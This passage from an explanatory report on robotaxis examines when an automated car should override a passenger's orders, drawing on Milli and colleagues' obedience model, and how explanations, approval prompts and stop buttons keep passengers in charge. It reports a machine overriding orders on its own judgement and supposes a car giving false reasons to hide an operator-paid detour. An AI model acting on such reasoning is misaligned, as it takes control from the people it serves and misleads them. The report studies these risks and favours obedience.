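Once the nurse has entered an address, the car has both an order and a guess about what she wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a machine should follow the order and when it should follow the guess. In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. At each step, the person gives an order and the robot decides whether to carry it out.

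The value of each option is a weighted sum of its features, such as the length and price of a trip. The person knows the weights, and the robot tries to infer them from her orders. She sometimes makes mistakes. Her chance of ordering an option is proportional to exp(value/*β*), so when *β* is close to zero she almost always orders the best one, and when *β* is very large she orders at random.

Suppose the nurse's hospital has two sites with similar names, East and West. In 50 rides she has entered East 45 times and West five times. If she always works at East, the five West orders were mistakes. A car that followed every order would have taken her to the right site 45 times, while a car already programmed with her preference could have overridden the mistakes and done so all 50 times.

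Milli and colleagues prove that if a person's orders are not always the best ones, a robot that has the right model and acts on its best estimate of her preferences will do better on average than one that always obeys. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. If her orders are always the best ones, the robot can do no better than obey. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the gain takes longer because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

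Overriding an order helps only if the car has the right model of its passenger. Suppose the nurse ran a clinic at West on four of those five days, and the car doesn't have her rota. The obedient car would now have been right 49 times. The car that overrode every West order would have been right only 46 times, and would have made her late for four clinics. Her orders are the same as before, but obeying them now works better than overriding them, because the car lacked one fact about her.

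Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten options and ten features. When the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included extra features that didn't matter, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that a model with too many features is much safer than one with too few.

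A missing feature can make a robot reject even the first order it receives. Suppose there are three supermarkets: one near and cheap, one far and expensive, and one exactly halfway between them in distance and price. The nurse asks for the middle one because her sister works there. If the car considers only distance and price, no set of weights makes that shop the best choice. By those measures, she should want the first if she prefers short, cheap trips and the last if she prefers long, expensive ones. The car would therefore wrongly conclude that she had made a mistake.

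The way the robot estimates her preferences also matters. One method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make her orders most probable and ignores any prior belief about what people want. Milli and colleagues show that a robot using this method will follow a person's first order if any robot that infers preferences from orders would. It also does equally well if the designer misjudges how often she makes mistakes, because changing *β* rescales all the weights and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The theoretically optimal method, which uses a prior, lacks both safeguards.

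Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect a bad model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and works out whether it would have obeyed each order taken by itself. A robot with a good model should find that it would have obeyed nearly all of them. If it would have refused many, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulation, this check improved the results when the model lacked features and did no harm otherwise. A car could do the same during a passenger's first ten rides without her noticing.

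These results come from proofs and simulated people, and they rest on some generous assumptions. In the model, the robot has no interests of its own and serves only the person giving it orders, so the results can't justify a detour that serves the fleet operator or the car's own motives. The model also counts only how good the outcome is. If the nurse resents being overruled even when the car is right, as the theory of reactance predicts, the advantage of disobeying shrinks or disappears. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people are much better.

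Their robot also can't ask questions, but a car can. When the nurse enters West, the right choice depends on how likely it is that she meant East. If only one West order in five has been a slip, the probability is 20 per cent, and by the thresholds in the earlier example the car should say nothing and drive to West. If half have been slips, it should ask. The car can't tell which is true from the orders alone, but it could ask "West today?" the first few times. Her answers would show how often she makes the mistake, and she might also mention the clinic.

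## Which explanations and controls keep the passenger in charge?

A passenger stays in charge of a trip if she can see where the car is going, hear about a change before it happens, and refuse the change without getting out. In experiments, people trusted a simulated car most when it explained an action in advance, and asking for their approval added little to that trust. But those experiments covered braking, lane changes and new routes. A request for approval matters more when the car proposes a new destination, because the passenger usually knows best where she needs to be.

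The evidence comes from driving simulators, videos, a European survey, interviews with robotaxi users in China, and operators' instructions to riders. Only the interviews covered real robotaxi rides, and no study used a car that chose its own goals.

### Permissions given in advance

Before a ride, a passenger could tell the company which decisions the car may make without asking. Robotaxis already have a few settings that passengers choose once for every ride, though none concerns goals. According to Waymo's *Accessibility features*, riders can choose full, standard or minimal spoken announcements and ask the service to minimise walking.

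Permission to choose goals would need more detail. The nurse might let the car stop at the pharmacy on the way home if her prescription is ready, the stop adds less than ten minutes and she isn't giving a colleague a lift. She could also limit how much the car may spend, or rule out stops that earn the operator a commission.

The passenger can also limit what the car infers by limiting its data. For example, a car without access to her calendar can't use it to infer a destination. In a simulator study reported in *Unlocking Trust and Acceptance in Tomorrow's Ride* (Demir, Meschtscherjakov and Gärtner, 2024), participants wanted to give permission before an assistant used their personal information.

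Even a little control can make people more willing to use a machine. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to rely on an imperfect statistical model. People chose the model far more often when they could adjust its forecasts. It made little difference whether they could move a forecast by 2 percentile points or by 10. People who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones, because they relied more on the model.

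This is more encouraging for designers than for passengers. If people care about having some control but hardly notice how much, a company could raise acceptance by letting the nurse choose between two cafés while still deciding for itself whether to stop. But a passenger has more reason to notice how little she can change than someone adjusting a forecast does, because she may miss work, while the forecaster loses only a little accuracy.

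Robotaxi users can also feel in control while having few choices. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 users in China, aged 19 to 29, and took 22 rides themselves. Users described a sense of agency that included control over the ride, freedom and ownership. But they complained that the cars picked them up and dropped them off only at fixed points. A human taxi driver can often stop wherever the passenger asks. Some of the feeling of freedom probably came from having the car to themselves, which gave them privacy but no extra say over where it went.

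### The destination on the screen

Waymo and Zoox, another American robotaxi company, have the passenger tap a button to start the ride. If the screen shows the destination next to that button, a passenger who asked for Beech Street but sees a beach on the map can correct the mistake before the car moves.

A display gives the passenger real control only if it shows the destination that the driving software is using. If it shows the address she typed while the operator has sent the car somewhere else, she would feel more in charge than a passenger with no screen and would probably take longer to object. A designer could prevent this by having the display take the destination from the route planner and show whether it came from the passenger, the car's prediction or the operator. When the destination changed, the old one could stay on the screen with a button to restore it.

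In interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and partially sighted people said they were used to trusting others with their safety, and some found the idea of a driverless car less strange for that reason. They still wanted to know about unusual manoeuvres. Passengers can blame a human driver who behaves oddly, but when there is no driver, they may blame driverless vehicles in general. For passengers who can't see a screen, the car should say the destination aloud at the start and again whenever it changes.

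A passenger who can see the destination may not be able to change it. Waymo's help page *At a glance* describes trips with up to four stops, and Capital One's *A Guide to Using Waymo Taxis* notes that riders can add stops on the car's screen. According to the guide, changing the destination during the ride can affect the price, but a detour by the car does not. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) has instructions for ending a ride early but none for changing its destination.

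### An explanation before the car acts

An explanation can tell a passenger what the car is about to do, why, or both. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared these options in *Why did my car just do that?*, a simulator study in which 64 students drove a car that could brake by itself to avoid a collision. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both pieces of information in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

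Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran off the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, versus 1.06 for those who also heard why. Drivers also accepted the system more when the message included the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" led drivers to think the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. They also report that hearing both the action and the reason made drivers anxious, but that result is unreliable because their figures for mood contradict their description of the scale.

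The safety result doesn't apply to a passenger because she doesn't steer, but the preference for reasons probably does. The nurse learns nothing new from "turning left" because she can already feel the turn, but she learns from "turning left to charge the battery" that the car has added a stop.

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations with people who were closer to being passengers. Their 32 participants sat in a simulated car that did all the driving, and none took over. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on every drive the car responded to another driver, a police vehicle and a reason to change route. The drives differed in how the car communicated:

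- It gave no explanation.
- It explained seven seconds before acting.
- It explained within a second after acting.
- It explained, then asked seven seconds later for permission to act.

Participants trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. The average trust rating across explanations given before and after the action was no higher than the rating when the car gave no explanation. Explanations that came too late were therefore of little use, like the late suggestions in Piersigilli and Caruso's study. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

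One weakness in the design is that each way of communicating came with its own set of events. The car that explained beforehand met an oversized vehicle, while the one that explained afterwards met a truck that stopped abruptly. The abrupt stop sounds more alarming and could have lowered trust whatever the car said. Du and colleagues could have ruled this out by rotating the events between the four drives as well as changing their order.

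Wrong explanations can also do harm. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), 232 people watched videos of a simulated self-driving car in 24 situations. The driving in each situation was always the same, but the explanation was either accurate, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the action and the reason. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for instance, one wrong explanation gave a cyclist as the reason, and the other also described the braking as a merge to the right.

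| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on it rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A false explanation alone accounted for more than half of the drop in comfort and confidence. People thought less of the driving even though it hadn't changed. That may have been reasonable, because a car that misclassifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may brake correctly this time but get the next person's speed wrong. If separate software produces the explanation, however, an error in it is weak evidence of bad driving.

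An explanation keeps a passenger in charge only if it is true and she can act on it. People in this experiment easily spotted the wrong explanations because they could see the road, but a passenger can't see a car's goals. If the car says it is leaving the freeway because of traffic when the operator has paid it to pass a shop, she may believe it and feel reassured.

Demir and colleagues' study shows that explanations can reassure passengers even when they have no power to act. The 25 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulated car with a disconnected steering wheel and pedals while a voice assistant made ten announcements. They rated the safety-related announcements, about heavy rain and an emergency vehicle, as more useful than those giving personal or routine information. One participant said of the car slowing down in the rain, "I can't intervene", but added that knowing about it made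 them feel secure.

That feeling was reasonable, since slowing down in heavy rain served the participant's interests. But the same style of announcement could make a passenger feel secure about a detour that didn't serve their interests. The study had no group without the assistant, so it can't show how much the announcements raised trust. Nearly everyone read, played games or did something similar during the ride, but they might have done so in a silent car too. Not every announcement was welcome, either. Participants rated one about a building lowest, and one participant found it condescending when Iris told them to stay calm.

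### When approval becomes a burden or a reflex

Participants in Du and colleagues' study gave lower trust ratings to the car that asked for permission than to the car that explained and then acted, and they considered the car that asked less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, though, these two cars came out about equal, and both ranked above the one that explained afterwards. Participants may have based their rankings partly on something the rating questions didn't cover, such as having a say.

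These particular questions may have made the car seem incompetent. It asked whether to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, which a driver has to do anyway, and whether to change route because it couldn't make out the lane markings. A passenger can't help much with either decision, but she can say whether she wants to stop at the pharmacy. The low rating is therefore evidence against asking passengers how to drive, but only weak evidence against asking them where to go.

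People seem willing to make decisions for a car when the alternative is driving it. In *Towards Cooperative Driving*, Walch, Sieber and colleagues had 32 drivers watch film trailers in a simulated self-driving car until it came upon a broken-down vehicle. The car then offered to turn off before the obstacle, and sometimes also to overtake it, but the driver could take over instead. Each driver went through this 12 times. Of the 256 cases in which the offers were legal, drivers accepted an offer in 238 (93 per cent).

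In another 128 cases a road sign made every offer illegal, so the right response was to take over. Drivers still accepted an illegal offer 19 times, or 15 per cent. Three of the ten people responsible said they had misread the sign, which explains five of the 19 cases. The others may also have misread it, or may have accepted without checking. These drivers had more reason to check than passengers would, because Walch and colleagues had warned them that some offers would be illegal and had promised a prize to the two best performers, with traffic violations counting against them.

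Passengers would also have less practice at finding mistakes than the drivers in this experiment, for whom a third of the offers were bad. If a robotaxi made 1,000 proposals and ten were bad, passengers as careful as those drivers would approve one or two of the ten. If they had got used to saying yes without listening after months of good proposals, they would approve all ten, and the company could point out that they had agreed every time. Asking for approval would then shift the blame to passengers without giving them any more control.

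A passenger is more likely to think about her answer if the car asks only before it changes the destination, spends her money, lets someone else in or makes a promise on her behalf. Refusing should also be easy. Drivers in Walch and colleagues' study had to take the wheel if they said no, which probably raised the acceptance rate. If a passenger says no, the car should continue to her original destination.

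Passengers may need more than 10 seconds to veto a car's decision. Drivers in the same experiment took 10 to 11 seconds on average to choose after the options appeared, even though they were awake, knew a question was coming and had already heard a four-second warning. To give passengers 15 seconds to object, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has to announce a stop at least 200 metres before the turn. With a shorter window, many passengers couldn't object in time. Some would learn of the stop only after the turn, so the car should also let them reverse the decision later.

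### Stopping and getting out

Passengers can't drive a robotaxi, so their strongest control is usually a button for requesting that it pull over. Waymo's *In-car features* says riders can use the screens, seats and windows, but all other controls are off-limits. Zoox's cars have no steering wheel.

| | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Asking to stop | Button in the app or on the screen | Button on the screen, or a call to staff |
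| What happens next | The car looks for a safe spot; the rider can cancel | Staff confirm the request; the car stops at the earliest safe opportunity |
| Human help | Screen or app | Screen, overhead button, phone, or the app in some cities |

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, riders could likewise ask the car to pull over or contact support.

In each case the passenger makes a request and the company's software or staff decide when to carry it out. The delay is sensible on a freeway, where stopping at once could kill her. But the button works only as well as the car's judgement of what is safe, so it may not reassure a passenger who no longer trusts that judgement.

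Zoox tells riders who need to get out in an emergency to try the door button on the screen first and then call staff. They may pull the emergency handle if staff tell them to leave immediately or if they can't reach anyone. The handle is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on software or a phone connection, so it gives passengers the most direct control, but it is also the most dangerous to use in traffic.

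None of these controls sends the car to the passenger's original destination, so the stop button is a poor remedy when the car chooses a goal she doesn't want. She may put up with a detour she dislikes because the alternative is standing at the roadside. A button that restored her original destination would let her refuse the detour without being stranded, so it would be a better test of whether she had accepted the detour.

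The company can end the ride too. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped short of its passenger's destination because staff had learned of a planned protest, and support suggested he take an Uber or Lyft, according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?*. The company may have had good reasons, but the passenger had no say in the decision.

### Calling a person

Many people would feel more comfortable in a self-driving car if a human supervised it, especially from inside the car. *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars* (Kaszas and Roberts, 2023) analysed a 2019 survey of 27,565 people across the European Union. About 70 per cent said they would feel fairly or totally comfortable in a fully automated vehicle with a human operator on board. The figure fell to 37 per cent with a remote operator and 22 per cent with no supervision.

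Hardly any of these people could have ridden in a driverless car, so they were imagining all three cases. Some, unlike the majority, felt more comfortable with less supervision. This view was especially common in Romania, Hungary and Poland, and Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people there may trust strangers less.

The same paper cites Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people want humans involved in automated decisions. But the forecasters in that study wanted to adjust the result themselves, while the survey asked about supervision by someone else. A remote supervisor may make a passenger feel safer without giving them more say over the trip.

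Remote help also has practical limits. Zoox's overhead emergency button calls the company, not the emergency services, and the company warns in its manual of a possible short delay. Waymo says on a help page that it monitors all its active cars and that staff can reach a stopped one within a few minutes and drive the passenger the rest of the way. This is the best remedy for an interrupted ride, but it is less useful while the car is moving, as the couple in the construction zone found when nobody answered their call for help. Deng and He's users in China were also unsure what to do in an emergency, so a button may not help if the company hasn't explained it.

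A passenger also needs to know whether she is hearing the car or a person. According to Zoox's guide for emergency crews (2025), remote operators can play recorded messages in its cars about the vehicle's planned actions. These staff work for the company. They can correct a misheard address or a software error, but they might have no authority to cancel a detour the company itself ordered. When a Waymo left with Di Jin's suitcase, talking to customer support didn't bring the car back. To keep a passenger in charge, the company would have to give its staff both the means and the duty to restore her destination when she asks.

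### What the rules require

Regulators have written more about how a car drives and stops than about who chooses its destination. The UN's June 2026 rules probably don't cover who makes that choice. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires that passengers be able to request a stop. California requires a two-way link between the passengers of a driverless car and a remote operator.

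UN Regulation No. 171 deals more directly with unrequested actions, but in cars with a driver. It covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The first version, in force since September 2024, let these systems carry out manoeuvres that the driver had started or confirmed. A later amendment also let them start manoeuvres themselves on motorways, such as lane changes. This moves from Level 2 towards Levels 3 and 4 on the scale of initiative. Regulators accepted it provided that a driver is watching and can override the car.

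A robotaxi passenger has no steering wheel to override the car with, so the same condition can't protect her. The manoeuvres in Regulation No. 171 are also tactical. The car may change lanes without being asked, but the driver still decides where it is going. A robotaxi that chose to take the nurse to the coast could drive there safely, keep the line to its staff open and pull over when she asked, without ever offering to take her to the hospital.
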